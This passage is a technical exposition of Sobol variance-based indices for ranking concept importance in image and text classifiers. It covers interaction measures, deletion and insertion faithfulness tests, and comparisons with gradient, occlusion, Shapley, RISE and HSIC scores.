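The standard design gives a first-order and a total index for every concept. The gap between them, STᵢ − Sᵢ, measures how much the effect of concept *i* depends on the other concepts, and it equals the sum of the Sobol indices of all subsets that contain concept *i* and at least one other concept. If the gap is zero, a given change to the concept's mask changes the output score by the same amount whatever the other masks are.

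Fel and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a lynx, using one heatmap of first-order indices and one of total indices. The eyes matter by themselves, but the tips of the ears matter only if an eye is visible. To see how such a case affects the indices, consider the made-up formula Y = 2e + 2et, where *e* is the eye's mask and *t* is the mask of the ear tips, each 0 or 1 with equal chance.

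| Region | First-order index | Total index | Gap | Gap as a share of the total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 10% |
| Ear tips | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 50% |

The gap between the total and first-order indices is the same for the eye and the ear tips because the only interaction is between them. Dividing each gap by the region's total index shows that this interaction accounts for half of the ear tips' influence and a tenth of the eye's. The ear tips have no effect without an eye, but their first-order index is positive because the eye is present in half of the draws.

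Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets changed photographs in several ways at once, for example by blurring, rotating and erasing parts, and measured how the activations inside three image classifiers varied (*Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, 2025). The order of the changes had low first-order indices but high total indices, so it acted almost entirely through interactions. This is plausible, since the order can matter only if the changes themselves affect the activations.

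The gap between a concept's total and first-order indices cannot exceed the share of variance due to all interactions together, which is 1 minus the sum of the first-order indices. If the first-order indices add up to 0.95, every gap is at most 0.05, and two concepts can rank in a different order under the two indices only if their first-order indices differ by less than 0.05.

### Finding out which concepts interact

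A gap shows that a concept interacts with others, but not which ones. The two lynx heatmaps show that the effect of the ear tips depends on another concept, but not that this concept is the eye. To find that out, the analyst needs the pair index Sᵢⱼ, which is the Sobol index of the pair's own term. In the chainsaw example, this index is 0.10 for blade and engine.

Some papers report a "closed" pair index instead. *Adaptive use of replicated Latin Hypercube Designs for computing Sobol' sensitivity indices* (2021) defines it as the share of variance due to both inputs together, which equals Sᵢ + Sⱼ + Sᵢⱼ. The trunk and the blade have a closed index of 0.60 although they do not interact.

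Estimating Sᵢⱼ takes another table for each concept. The existing table C⁽ʲ⁾ is A with column *j* from B. The new table D⁽ⁱ⁾ is B with column *i* from A. Matching rows of C⁽ʲ⁾ and D⁽ⁱ⁾ have the same value for mask *i*, which comes from A, and for mask *j*, which comes from B. All their other masks are independent. Half the mean squared difference between their logits therefore estimates the variance that remains when masks *i* and *j* are fixed. With *k* numbering the rows,

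Sᵢⱼ ≈ 1 − Σₖ (f(Cₖ⁽ʲ⁾) − f(Dₖ⁽ⁱ⁾))² / (2N·V) − Sᵢ − Sⱼ.

The full design then takes N(2r + 2) runs, the count given in *Global sensitivity analysis based on Gaussian-process metamodelling for complex biomechanical problems* (2022). For 25 concepts and N = 32, covering all 300 pairs of concepts takes 1,664 runs instead of 864.

A related measure needs no extra runs. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (2012) credits Saltelli with showing that the usual *r* + 2 tables already contain the total index of every pair. Matching rows of C⁽ⁱ⁾ and C⁽ʲ⁾ differ only in masks *i* and *j*, so half their mean squared difference, divided by V, estimates STᵢⱼ, the total index of the two concepts as a group. Then

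Tᵢⱼ = STᵢ + STⱼ − STᵢⱼ

is the share of variance from every interaction that involves both concepts, including those with third concepts. For blade and engine it is 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.70 = 0.10, and for trunk and blade 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.70 = 0.

Both measures are differences between estimates, so sampling error can easily hide a weak interaction or create a false one. If none of the 300 pairs interacted, about 15 would still appear to interact at the 95% confidence level by chance. A sensible procedure is to use Tᵢⱼ to shortlist pairs and then test each one directly.

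The direct test compares four runs. In a chainsaw row with masks of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for trunk, blade and engine, raising the blade's mask to 0.9 raises the logit by 1.44. If the engine's mask is 0.3 instead of 0.9, the same change raises the logit by only 0.48. The difference, −0.96, comes entirely from the interaction. The mean square of such differences over many rows, divided by 4V, is another estimate of Tᵢⱼ. It cannot be negative, and it is zero, apart from rounding error, for a pair that never interacts. The tables A, C⁽ⁱ⁾ and C⁽ʲ⁾ already supply three of the four runs, so each shortlisted pair needs only N more runs.

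### Where interactions come from

A weighted sum allows no interactions between concepts, so any interactions in the logit come from nonlinear steps above the concept layer. A single ReLU unit can produce one. If the masks m₁ and m₂ are each 0 or 1, max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) is 1 when both concepts are present and 0 otherwise. With different weights, 1 − max(0, 1 − m₁ − m₂) is 1 when at least one concept is present.

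A ReLU produces an interaction only if the masks move its input across zero. If the input stays positive for every combination of masks, the unit behaves linearly. Stronger masking is more likely to move the input across zero, so the measured interaction depends on how much the analyst removes. Language models have other nonlinear steps, such as normalisation layers. These divide the activations by their overall size, so removing one strong concept enlarges the others.

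The dictionary can also introduce interactions. *PolySAE* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations from both single coefficients and products of coefficients. With such a dictionary, two masks can interact even if everything above the concept layer is linear.

Converting logits to probabilities adds interactions, as the earlier example showed. Bahr and colleagues avoid this by converting each probability to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), before computing the indices. They still found a large interaction in a network that checks brand emblems on BMW cars. Brightness alone explained 23% of the variance, rotation alone 37%, and their interaction 40%. These figures are rough, because they come from a polynomial fitted to 100 photographs with a relative error of 0.23. They also measure the effects of changes to the whole picture, which pass through every layer of the network.

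### Do interactions change the ranking?

Fel and colleagues also used their deletion test to compare how well the total and first-order indices rank image regions, on 2,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks. Lower scores are better.

| Network | First-order ranking | Total ranking | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 0.170 | 0.121 | 0.235 |
| VGG16 | 0.147 | 0.109 | 0.168 |
| EfficientNet | 0.129 | 0.104 | 0.124 |
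| MobileNetV2 | 0.143 | 0.107 | 0.137 |

The total ranking did better than the first-order ranking on all four networks, and Fel and colleagues conclude that modeling interactions is critical. The last column suggests that interactions are only part of the explanation. On EfficientNet and MobileNetV2, the first-order ranking did slightly worse than removing regions at random. A ranking that correctly measured each region's separate effect should have done better than random removal, even if it missed every interaction.

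Sampling error is a likely cause. The pictures had 121 regions, so the average first-order index cannot exceed 1/121, or about 0.008. If the first-order ranking used the same N = 32 as the main experiments, the noise was far larger than that. For two regions with total indices of 0.02 each, Jansen's formula with random draws gives a standard error of roughly 0.07 for the difference between their first-order indices. The total estimates are much less noisy because they compare runs that differ in only one mask. Azzini and colleagues note more generally that the usual first-order and total estimators have quite different variances.

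The experiment supports using the total index when runs are scarce, but it does not show how much of the index's advantage comes from interactions. Repeating the experiment with enough runs for both rankings to stabilize would show this.

### What researchers have measured for concepts

No published study seems to report both indices for the concepts in a dictionary. CRAFT, *Sparks of Explainability* and *FACE* define Sobol indices for any subset of concepts but use only the total index as their score. *COCKATIEL* (2023), which adapts the method to language models, notes that Sobol indices can identify interactions but ranks concepts by their total indices. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) also uses total indices to rank the concepts behind positive and negative labels in two text classifiers.

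The closest measurements come from Ma, Mei and Sala's *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026). For each prompt to a language model, they took the 16 most active features of a sparse autoencoder and switched each one on or off with equal chance. They left the rest of the activations unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder could not rebuild, so keeping all 16 features restored the original activations exactly. They measured the share of the output's variance that the best additive formula did not explain. With on-off masks, this share is 1 minus the sum of the first-order indices.

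The median share ranged from 1.5% to 8.2% across six tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, for one fairly late layer in each of three models. By the bound given earlier, first-order and total indices would nearly always rank two of these features in the same order if the features differ clearly in importance. Interactions between pairs usually explained more than 60% of the remainder.

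Interactions were larger at early layers, where more of the network comes after the features. When the model Mistral-7B recalled facts, interactions accounted for 27% of the variance at layer 8 and 6% at layer 24. The share fell from the earliest to the latest layer in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B copying a name, where the share rose from 20% to 26%.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the interactions depend on the choice of directions. They replaced the 16 feature contributions with random mixtures of them that had the same sum and spanned the same space. The mixtures interacted more in all 18 combinations of model and task. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the interaction share rose from 2% to 12%. The same network can look nearly additive with one dictionary and much less so with another, so any report of an interaction share should name the dictionary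 used.

Ma and colleagues found much stronger interactions in a different experiment. They added 16 fixed directions at different layers of Llama-3.1 8B, in many combinations, and recorded the model's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. An additive formula left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and including interactions between pairs of directions reduced this to 39%. Part of the difference may come from using accuracy as the output, since scoring each answer as right or wrong is itself a nonlinear step.

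These results cover only language models and at most 16 features at a time. It is still unknown whether the concepts of an image classifier interact as weakly at a late layer.

### "Both needed" and "either is enough"

Even exact Sobol indices can be identical for a network that requires two concepts together and a network that requires only one of the two. Suppose that two concepts have independent on-off masks, m₁ and m₂, each equal to 1 with probability one half. In the first network, the logit Y is 1 only if both concepts are present, so Y = m₁m₂. In the second, it is 1 if at least one is present, so Y = m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂.

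| | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with neither concept | 0 | 0 |
| Logit with one concept | 0 | 1 |
| Logit with both concepts | 1 | 1 |
| First-order index of each concept | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Pair index | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Total index of each concept | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In both networks, the variance of the logit is 3/16. Switching one concept on raises the average logit by ½, so each single-mask term has a variance of 1/16. The pair term is (m₁ − ½)(m₂ − ½) in the first network and its negative in the second. Changing the sign doesn't affect the variance, which is 1/16 for both pair terms.

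Yet removing one concept destroys the prediction in the first network and has no effect in the second, where the concepts are redundant. An analyst who saw only the indices could not tell whether removing the blade alone would change the prediction.

Masks that are uniform between 0 and 1 have the same problem with these formulas, because they are also symmetric around ½. The two cases give different indices when the masks usually keep each concept. If each concept is kept with probability 0.95, the pair index is 0.03 when both are needed and 0.90 when either is enough. In a real network, where many effects overlap, a pair index that rises sharply as the masks keep more concepts suggests redundancy but doesn't prove it.

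A signed measure answers the question directly. With all the other masks fixed, it takes the difference

Δᵢⱼ = Y(both) − Y(only *i*) − Y(only *j*) + Y(neither).

This is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when both concepts are needed and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either is enough. A positive value means that the concepts reinforce each other, and a negative value means that they partly replace each other.

The Banzhaf interaction index, from game theory, is the equally weighted average of Δᵢⱼ over all on-off settings of the other masks. The Shapley interaction index averages the same difference but gives equal weight to each possible number of other concepts present. The Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap are later variants. For the two small networks, all four measures give 1 and −1.

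Ma and colleagues prove how the signed average relates to the Sobol pair index. For on-off masks with probability one half,

Sᵢⱼ = (average of Δᵢⱼ)² / (16 Var(Y)).

For the blade and the engine, Δ is always 4 and the variance with these masks is 4, so the pair index is 16/64 = 0.25, as found earlier. The Sobol index is the rescaled square of the signed measure, so it loses the sign.

An analyst can get all the signed averages at once by fitting a formula with one coefficient for each concept and each pair. For 16 features, Ma and colleagues fitted 137 coefficients to 256 runs per prompt. When they tested smaller numbers of runs, the pair formula ranked unseen combinations better than the additive formula in all 18 settings with 224 runs, but in only nine with 160. With 25 concepts there are 326 coefficients, so keeping the ratio of 224 runs to 137 coefficients would require about 530 runs,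 fewer than the 864 of the standard Sobol design at N = 32.

The sign of Δ depends on the choice of output. In the earlier probability example, each of two concepts added 4 to the logit, so Δ is 0 for the logit and the concepts are independent. For the probability, Δ is about −0.64 and the concepts are redundant, because either one alone already brings the probability close to 1.

Interactions of opposite sign can also cancel in the average. Suppose Y = m₁m₂(2m₃ − 1), so that concepts 1 and 2 together raise the logit when concept 3 is present and lower it when concept 3 is absent. Δ₁₂ is then 1 in half of the settings and −1 in the other half, so its average and the pair index S₁₂ are both zero. T₁₂, which also includes the pair's interactions with other concepts, is 0.25. An average near zero therefore rules out an interaction only if Tᵢⱼ is near zero as well.

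## Testing whether the ranking is faithful to the model

Accurate estimates of the Sobol indices do not guarantee a useful ranking. Researchers call a ranking faithful if the top concepts are the ones the network relies on for its prediction. They cannot observe these concepts directly in a trained network, so they usually test a ranking by removing or adding concepts in ranked order and measuring how the output changes.

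### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test starts with all of an image's concepts and removes them one at a time, from the top of the ranking down, by setting their coefficients to zero. After each removal, the analyst rebuilds the activations and records the logit, which should fall early if the ranking is faithful. An insertion test starts with every coefficient at zero and restores the concepts in the same order, so the logit should rise early. The area under the curve of the logit against the number of concepts removed or restored summarises each test. A lower area is better for deletion, and a higher area is better for insertion.

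The chainsaw formula, Y = 2m₁ + 4m₂m₃, shows which rankings do well on these tests. The total index is 0.30 for the trunk and 0.40 each for the blade and the engine. The areas below are fractions of the area under a constant curve at 6.

| Order | Logits during deletion | Deletion area | Logits during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade, engine, trunk | 6, 2, 2, 0 | 0.39 | 0, 0, 4, 6 | 0.39 |
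| Blade, trunk, engine | 6, 2, 0, 0 | 0.28 | 0, 0, 2, 6 | 0.28 |
| Trunk, blade, engine | 6, 4, 0, 0 | 0.39 | 0, 2, 2, 6 | 0.39 |

The first order ranks the concepts by total index, but the second does better on the deletion test. Removing the engine changes nothing once the blade is gone, so that step is wasted in the first order. The second order does worst on the insertion test, because the blade has no effect until the engine is added too. The third order puts the least important concept first and still ties with the first order on both tests. When concepts interact, a ranking from exact indices can therefore do worse than another ranking on a deletion test, and both tests are worth running.

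The tests also depend on the direction of each effect, which the indices don't measure. Suppose three concepts contribute 3, −2 and 1 to an additive logit. Their indices are 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07, and deleting them in that order takes the logit from 2 to −1, then 1, then 0. Deleting the negative concept last gives logits of 2, −1, −2 and 0, which is a better deletion curve.

### The μFidelity correlation

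Deletion and insertion use only the order of the concepts. A third measure, μFidelity, also uses the size of their scores. Fel and colleagues adapted it from heatmaps to concepts in their 2023 comparison. The analyst removes many random sets of *m* concepts and records the drop in the output for each set. With φᵢ as the importance score of concept *i*, μFidelity is the Pearson correlation, over the sets *S*, between

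Σ φᵢ (summed over the concepts in S) and Y(all concepts) − Y(all concepts except S).

A value of 1 means that the drop rises in exact proportion to the summed scores.

The correlation can depend heavily on *m*, because the measure adds up the scores as if the concepts did not interact. In the chainsaw example with *m* = 1, the trunk, blade and engine have total indices of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.40, and removing them individually lowers the logit by 2, 4 and 4, so the correlation is 1. With *m* = 2, removing the trunk and either of the other concepts lowers the logit by 6, while removing the blade and the engine lowers it by only 4. The blade and engine have the highest summed score, 0.80 against 0.70 for the other pairs, so the correlation is −1.

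Even for an additive output, the correlation for Sobol indices can be below 1 because the indices square the contributions. With *m* = 1, contributions of 3, 2 and 1 give a correlation of 0.99. If the second contribution is −2 instead, the correlation drops to 0.52.

Fel and colleagues applied all three measures at four depths of a ResNet50. The results, averaged over eight importance scores, improved closer to the output, where fewer layers separate the concepts from the prediction.

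### CRAFT's test against TCAV

The main evidence for ranking concepts by Sobol index comes from CRAFT, in which Fel and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on selected ImageNet classes with ResNet50V2. For each of five seeds, they drew 100,000 images at random and ranked the concepts separately by total Sobol index and by TCAV score.

The Sobol rankings gave steeper curves in both tests, whether the concepts came from non-negative matrix factorisation, PCA, independent component analysis (ICA) or another factorisation method, RCA, so the advantage does not depend on one kind of dictionary. Fel and colleagues published the curves, with bands for the spread between seeds, but not the areas under them, which makes the size of the advantage hard to state.

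With so many images, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But all the images went through the same network, so the test provides little evidence about other architectures. TCAV is also a weak baseline, because several concepts can share its maximum score of 1, which leaves their order arbitrary. A simpler score that measures the size of each effect might also have outperformed TCAV.

### Text classifiers

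Jourdan, Picard and colleagues extended the method to text in *COCKATIEL*. They tested it on a RoBERTa language model fine-tuned to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They removed and added concepts in order of total Sobol index, in random order, and in reverse order of the index. The Sobol order did better than the random order and much better than the reversed one. They averaged the curves over 10 sets of 10,000 reviews, which must overlap because the dataset has only 50,000. As with CRAFT, they published the curves but not the areas under them.

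This result shows that the index carries information about the classifier, but the test was less demanding than CRAFT's. It compared the index only with a random order, which almost any score related to a concept's effect should beat. The test may also have involved no interactions between concepts. The team added a ReLU to the classifier's last hidden layer to make the activations non-negative. If they took the concepts from that layer, only a weighted sum separates them from the logit, so the logit is additive in the concepts.

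A second experiment tested whether the concepts match human ones. The team trained RoBERTa to predict whether a beer review gave an overall score above 3, then compared its concepts with the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste that people had marked in 994 reviews. With 20 concepts, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 47, compared with 40.9 for the best earlier method. For each aspect, the team picked the concept that matched the annotations best, which favours their method somewhat. They did not use the Sobol indices in this comparison, so it tests the dictionary of concepts, not their ranking.

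They also compared RoBERTa with an LSTM, an older and simpler type of language model. Three concepts dominated the indices for each class in RoBERTa, but only one did in the LSTM. The team concluded that the LSTM processes the reviews in a more basic way. Part of the difference could come from the size of the concept dictionaries, since the team's examples use 20 concepts for RoBERTa and five for the LSTM.

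### Removing concepts to make a classifier fairer

*TaCo* (2023) uses the indices to choose which concepts to remove permanently. The method splits a language model's final embedding, the list of numbers that represents a text, into concepts. It then computes two Sobol indices for each concept, one for predicting the label, such as a person's occupation, and one for predicting a sensitive attribute, such as gender. It aims to remove concepts that matter a lot for the sensitive attribute but little for the label. A new classifier then learns to predict the label from what remains.

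Jourdan (2024) reports in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, a doctoral thesis that covers both methods, that this produces less biased embeddings. Training a new classifier on the remaining concepts is a harder test than deletion, because the new classifier can learn to use any trace of gender that is left, while the network in a deletion test stays fixed. If the new classifier finds no trace, the removed concepts together carried most of the gender information. Showing that the Sobol index chose them well would also require removing the same number of concepts chosen by another score and comparing the results.

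### FACE adopts the index

*FACE* changes how the concepts are found but still scores them with the Sobol index. It penalises the factorisation when the upper part of the network gives different class probabilities for the rebuilt activations than for the original ones. It cites CRAFT's comparison with TCAV for the choice of importance score and does not repeat the comparison.

Its deletion and insertion tests compare dictionaries using classification accuracy instead of the logit. The deletion score is the area *above* the curve, so higher is better in both columns. The results below are for ResNet-34, with 25 concepts and 10,000 correctly classified images from ten ImageNet classes. ICE is an earlier method that also uses non-negative matrix factorisation.

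| Dictionary | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 |

These differences show that the tests depend strongly on the dictionary. Even changing the starting point of the factorisation can change the result. For the class "golf", FACE had a deletion score of 0.39 from a random start and 0.92 from a structured one. Comparing importance scores is therefore informative only if they all rank the same concepts.

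A poor reconstruction also limits the deletion score. ResNet-34 correctly classified all the original images of trains, but only 40% of the activations that CRAFT reconstructed for them. Removing concepts can therefore lower the accuracy by at most 40 percentage points, however good the ranking is.

Ma and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing variance-based scores in their work on language models. They tested how well their fitted formulas ranked unseen combinations of features, but they did not test rankings by Sobol index.

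### What people learned from the explanations

Fel and colleagues also tested whether CRAFT helps people understand a model, using a benchmark that some of them had developed earlier. In each of three rounds, participants recruited online saw five images with the model's predictions and an explanation of each, then predicted the model's output for seven new images without explanations. The usefulness score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so 1 means the explanations made no difference.

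| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Best of six heatmap methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

In the husky task, people try to spot a bias in the model. With CRAFT, participants predicted the model correctly 94% of the time on average, compared with 62% without explanations. The leaves task uses plant images that untrained people find hard to classify, and CRAFT's lead over the best heatmap there was tiny. The benchmark's control groups scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 on the three tasks, so a difference of 0.02 means little, especially with only 22 to 32 participants per group for the concept methods. No method helped in the fox task, where people tried to understand complex failures.

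These scores measure the whole explanation. CRAFT and ACE differ in how they cut up images, find concepts and score those concepts, and any of these differences could explain CRAFT's lead. Heatmaps alone account for the difference between 1.38 and 1.53 on the husky task. To isolate the effect of the Sobol index, an experiment would need to show every group the same concepts and change only their ranking, for example by using TCAV scores or a random order.

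Another experiment tested whether the concepts are coherent. Fel and colleagues showed 73 volunteers sets of five image crops, one of which came from a different concept. Machine learning experts found the odd one out 70% of the time and non-experts 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. For the sub-concepts that CRAFT extracts from an earlier layer, experts scored 75% and non-experts 67%, but only the non-experts' increase was statistically significant. These results support the way CRAFT finds concepts but don't test how it ranks them.

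### Does the deletion test favour the index?

The main objection to CRAFT's fidelity test is that it removes concepts in much the same way as the Sobol index does. Both shrink coefficients towards zero, rebuild the activations from the same dictionary and record the same logit, whereas TCAV does none of these things. If zeroing several concepts produces activations that the network does not normally receive, the network's unusual outputs affect both the index and the test, and the two may agree for that reason rather than because the ranking is faithful to the model.

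Despite this similarity, ranking concepts by the total index does not guarantee the best result on a deletion test. The index averages over masks that remove about half of the concept content, while a deletion test starts from the intact image and removes concepts in a single order. The total-index order lost the deletion test in the chainsaw example, and the total index lost to removing one word at a time in the 2021 experiment on film reviews. A deletion test is appropriate if the claim is only about how the logit changes when concepts are removed, but it gives weaker support to a claim about how the network handles ordinary photographs.

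An analyst can check how much the shared procedure matters by changing the way the test removes concepts:

- Subtract uᵢvᵢ from the original activations instead of rebuilding them from the dictionary. This keeps the part of the activations that the dictionary cannot express.
- Replace the coefficient with that of a randomly chosen image of the same class, which usually keeps the activations more realistic than a zero.
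- Edit the photograph itself, for example by painting out the saw blade, and run the whole network. The edit may leave traces that affect the prediction, but it doesn't depend on the dictionary.

If the Sobol ranking beats a rival only when the test sets coefficients to zero, its advantage probably comes from the shared procedure.

### Checks with known answers

A more convincing test uses a case where the right answer is known. The caption experiment that Kim and colleagues used to test TCAV would also suit Sobol indices, because accuracy on pictures without captions shows how much each network relied on the captions. An analyst could extract a dictionary of concepts from each network, identify the caption concept by adding and removing captions, and check whether its Sobol index is higher in networks that relied more on captions. The test could fail because of either the dictionary or the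 index, so the analyst should first confirm that the dictionary contains a clear caption concept.

A quicker check is to add a known effect directly to the output. Suppose the chainsaw picture also contains grass, which has no effect on the logit. Adding 2m₄ to the logit, where m₄ is the mask for grass, raises the variance by 1/3, from 10/9 to 13/9. The total index of grass should then be 3/13, or about 0.23, and that of the blade should fall from 0.40 to 4/13, or about 0.31. The same check works on a real network, provided the chosen concept had an index of zero beforehand. It tests whether the code is correct and the number of model runs is sufficient, but not whether the concept means what its name suggests.

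For an image with few active concepts, the analyst can run the model on every combination of present and absent concepts. Ten concepts require 1,024 runs, little more than the 864 in the standard design for 25 concepts at N = 32. The results give the exact indices for on-off masks and the best possible deletion curve. The analyst can then measure how far a ranking falls short of the best one, which is more informative than knowing that it beats a random order.

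Another check is to randomise the network's weights, because an explanation of what a network has learned should change when the learning is erased. When Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a ResNet50V2 with random weights, the top concepts for "chain saw" were very different from the trained network's and reflected mainly colours. This tests how CRAFT finds concepts more than how it ranks them, since the two networks have different concept dictionaries.

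The analyst can test the ranking by randomising only the upper part and keeping the lower part and the dictionary. The old and new rankings will usually be somewhat similar, because a concept with a large coefficient tends to have a large effect whatever the weights are. Suppose the upper part is a weighted sum, two concepts have coefficients of 4 and 1, and the effect of one unit of each is drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The first concept then gets the higher index in 84% of draws. If the trained network's ranking is much like the average ranking over many random upper parts, it mostly reflects which concepts are strongly present in the image.

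Repeating the analysis with new seeds shows how much of a ranking is due to chance. Changing the seed for the masks tests only the sampling error. Using new images and a new starting point for the factorisation also tests the dictionary, which can change between runs. Retraining the network tests whether the finding holds for other weights. Fel and colleagues found little variation between their runs. This suggests that the result is repeatable, but a mistake in the code would also repeat, and planting a known effect is a better way to catch it.

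## Choosing between Sobol indices and other importance scores

CRAFT tested the total Sobol index only against TCAV, but many other scores can rank the same concepts. In their 2023 comparison, Fel and colleagues observed that most methods for scoring pixels can also score concepts if the analyst applies them to the concept coefficients and the upper part of the network. These scores take anywhere from one model run to thousands. They can also rank different concepts as most important, because they measure different things.

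### Concepts from the penultimate layer

The penultimate layer is the last one before the logits. If the concepts come from this layer, the upper part is a weighted sum, and the logit is

Y = b + c₁m₁ + c₂m₂ + … + cᵣmᵣ.

The contribution cᵢ is the coefficient of concept *i* multiplied by the amount that one unit of the concept adds to the logit.

As mask *i* varies, the logit follows a line with slope cᵢ whatever the other masks are. The first-order and total indices are therefore equal, as in the earlier discussion of layers:

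Sᵢ = STᵢ = cᵢ² / (c₁² + c₂² + … + cᵣ²).

The indices are the same for any mask distribution that all the concepts share, because the distribution's variance cancels. Sampling can only add error here. With 32 rows of random masks, Jansen's estimate of each numerator has a standard error of about 21%.

In the earlier example, the contributions are 3, 1 and −2, with b = 0, and the indices are 0.64, 0.07 and 0.29. Deleting concepts from highest index to lowest therefore removes the negative concept second, which raises the logit.

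Several other scores keep the sign:

- Gradient times coefficient multiplies each coefficient by the slope of the logit at the intact image. The slope is constant here, so the scores are 3, 1 and −2.
- Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight path from all coefficients at zero to their actual values, then multiplies it by the coefficient. This also gives 3, 1 and −2. (Fel and colleagues' derivation gives half these values because of a slip in the integral, which doesn't affect the ranking.)
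- Occlusion removes one concept at a time and records how far the logit falls, which is again 3, 1 and −2.
- RISE averages the logit over random masks that leave concept *i* whole. The scores are 2.5, 1.5 and 0, in the same order as the contributions.

All four scores rank the negative concept last, which is the better order for deletion.

### The optimality theorems

Fel and colleagues proved that these four scores achieve the best possible deletion, insertion and μFidelity results at the penultimate layer. In the deletion test, the logit after *n* removals is its starting value minus the removed contributions, so it is lowest when those are the *n* largest. Removing concepts in order from largest to smallest contribution achieves this for every *n*, which gives the smallest possible area under the curve. Adding concepts in the same order makes the logit rise fastest in the insertion test,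 so any score that ranks concepts by contribution is optimal on both tests.

The μFidelity test compares removed sets of equal size *m*. If a score has the form a·cᵢ + d, with *a* positive, its sum over a removed set is *a* times the drop in the logit plus the constant *md*, so its correlation with the drop is exactly 1. RISE has this form with a = ½.

The Sobol index is not on the list because it squares the contributions, which can change their order. If no contribution is negative, ranking by Sobol index is also optimal for deletion and insertion, but μFidelity can still fall below 1 unless the square root of each index is used. Contributions can be negative even with non-negative matrix factorisation, because the network's weights can be negative.

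The theorems assume that a good ranking makes the logit fall quickly. By that standard, the concept that contributes −2 is the least important of the three. The Sobol index ranks it second, which is the right ranking for an analyst who wants the strongest influences in either direction.

For the rest of their paper, Fel and colleagues combined non-negative matrix factorisation at the penultimate layer with integrated gradients. The theorems give no reason to prefer integrated gradients to the other three scores at that layer, because all four give the same ranking. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested how well concept explanations help a language model predict a text classifier's outputs. They cited the same theorems but chose gradient times coefficient because it is simple and efficient. That seems the better choice at the penultimate layer, since one gradient gives every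 contribution exactly.

### Where the scores diverge

The proofs don't apply to earlier layers, where the part of the network above the layer is nonlinear. Fel and colleagues compared the scores at four depths of a ResNet50, using 30 steps for integrated gradients and 32 designs for the Sobol index. They published the results for the eight individual scores only as curves.

Three small formulas show how the scores can differ. The first is the weighted sum above, and the second is the chainsaw formula. In the third, either of two concepts is enough to produce the full logit. The table also includes the Shapley value, which is the average change in the logit when a concept is added, over every order of adding the concepts.

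| Score | 3m₁ + m₂ − 2m₃ | 2m₁ + 4m₂m₃ | m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times coefficient | 3, 1, −2 | 2, 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Occlusion | 3, 1, −2 | 2, 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 3, 1, −2 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 3, 1, −2 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| RISE, uniform masks | 2.5, 1.5, 0 | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Total Sobol index, uniform masks | 0.64, 0.07, 0.29 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.57, 0.57 |

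Occlusion and gradient times coefficient both start from the intact image. For the chainsaw, they give the full 4 to both the blade and the engine, so the scores add up to 10 although the logit is 6. When either concept alone is enough, both scores are zero, because removing one concept changes nothing while the other is present. An analyst who relied on occlusion would conclude that neither concept matters. The total Sobol index avoids this mistake because its masks often weaken both concepts at once.

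Occlusion and gradient times coefficient give the same scores in this table only because each formula is linear in each mask separately. They differ in the earlier dog's-head example, where the logit stops rising once the coefficient reaches 1. At a coefficient of 2, gradient times coefficient is 0, while occlusion and integrated gradients are both 10.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values each add up to the difference between the intact logit and the logit with no concepts, so they split the chainsaw's blade-engine interaction between those two concepts. The trunk then gets the same score as the blade, although removing the blade lowers the logit twice as much as removing the trunk. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are identical whenever the output is linear in each mask, but they can differ for a real network.

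The fixed total also provides a check on accuracy. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stopping rule for integrated gradients on sparse-autoencoder features. The calculation starts with 16 steps and repeatedly doubles the number, up to 128. It stops once the scores add up to within 1% of the total change in the output and a further doubling keeps at least 48 of the top 50 features.

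### RISE and HSIC

Like the Sobol index, RISE and HSIC use random masks, but they do not need a separate C table for each concept. The analyst runs the model on *N* sets of masks and reuses the results for every concept, so the number of model runs does not grow with the number of concepts.

The RISE score E[Y | mᵢ = 1] equals f₀ + fᵢ(1) in the notation of the Hoeffding decomposition. It depends only on a concept's average effect, so it is the same for all three chainsaw concepts, as is the first-order index. Subtracting the mean logit f₀ from the score shows whether a concept raises or lowers the logit on average. For contributions of 3, 1 and −2, the result is 1.5, 0.5 and −1.

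HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures the statistical dependence between one concept's mask and the output. It compares every pair of runs, and the score is high if runs with similar masks for the concept also have similar outputs. The analyst chooses the functions, called kernels, that define "similar". With the simplest kernels, HSIC is the squared covariance between mask and output. If the output is a weighted sum of the masks, these scores have the same proportions as the Sobol indices, and they also don't show whether a concept raises or lowers the output. Other kernels can detect a mask that changes the spread of the output but not its mean.

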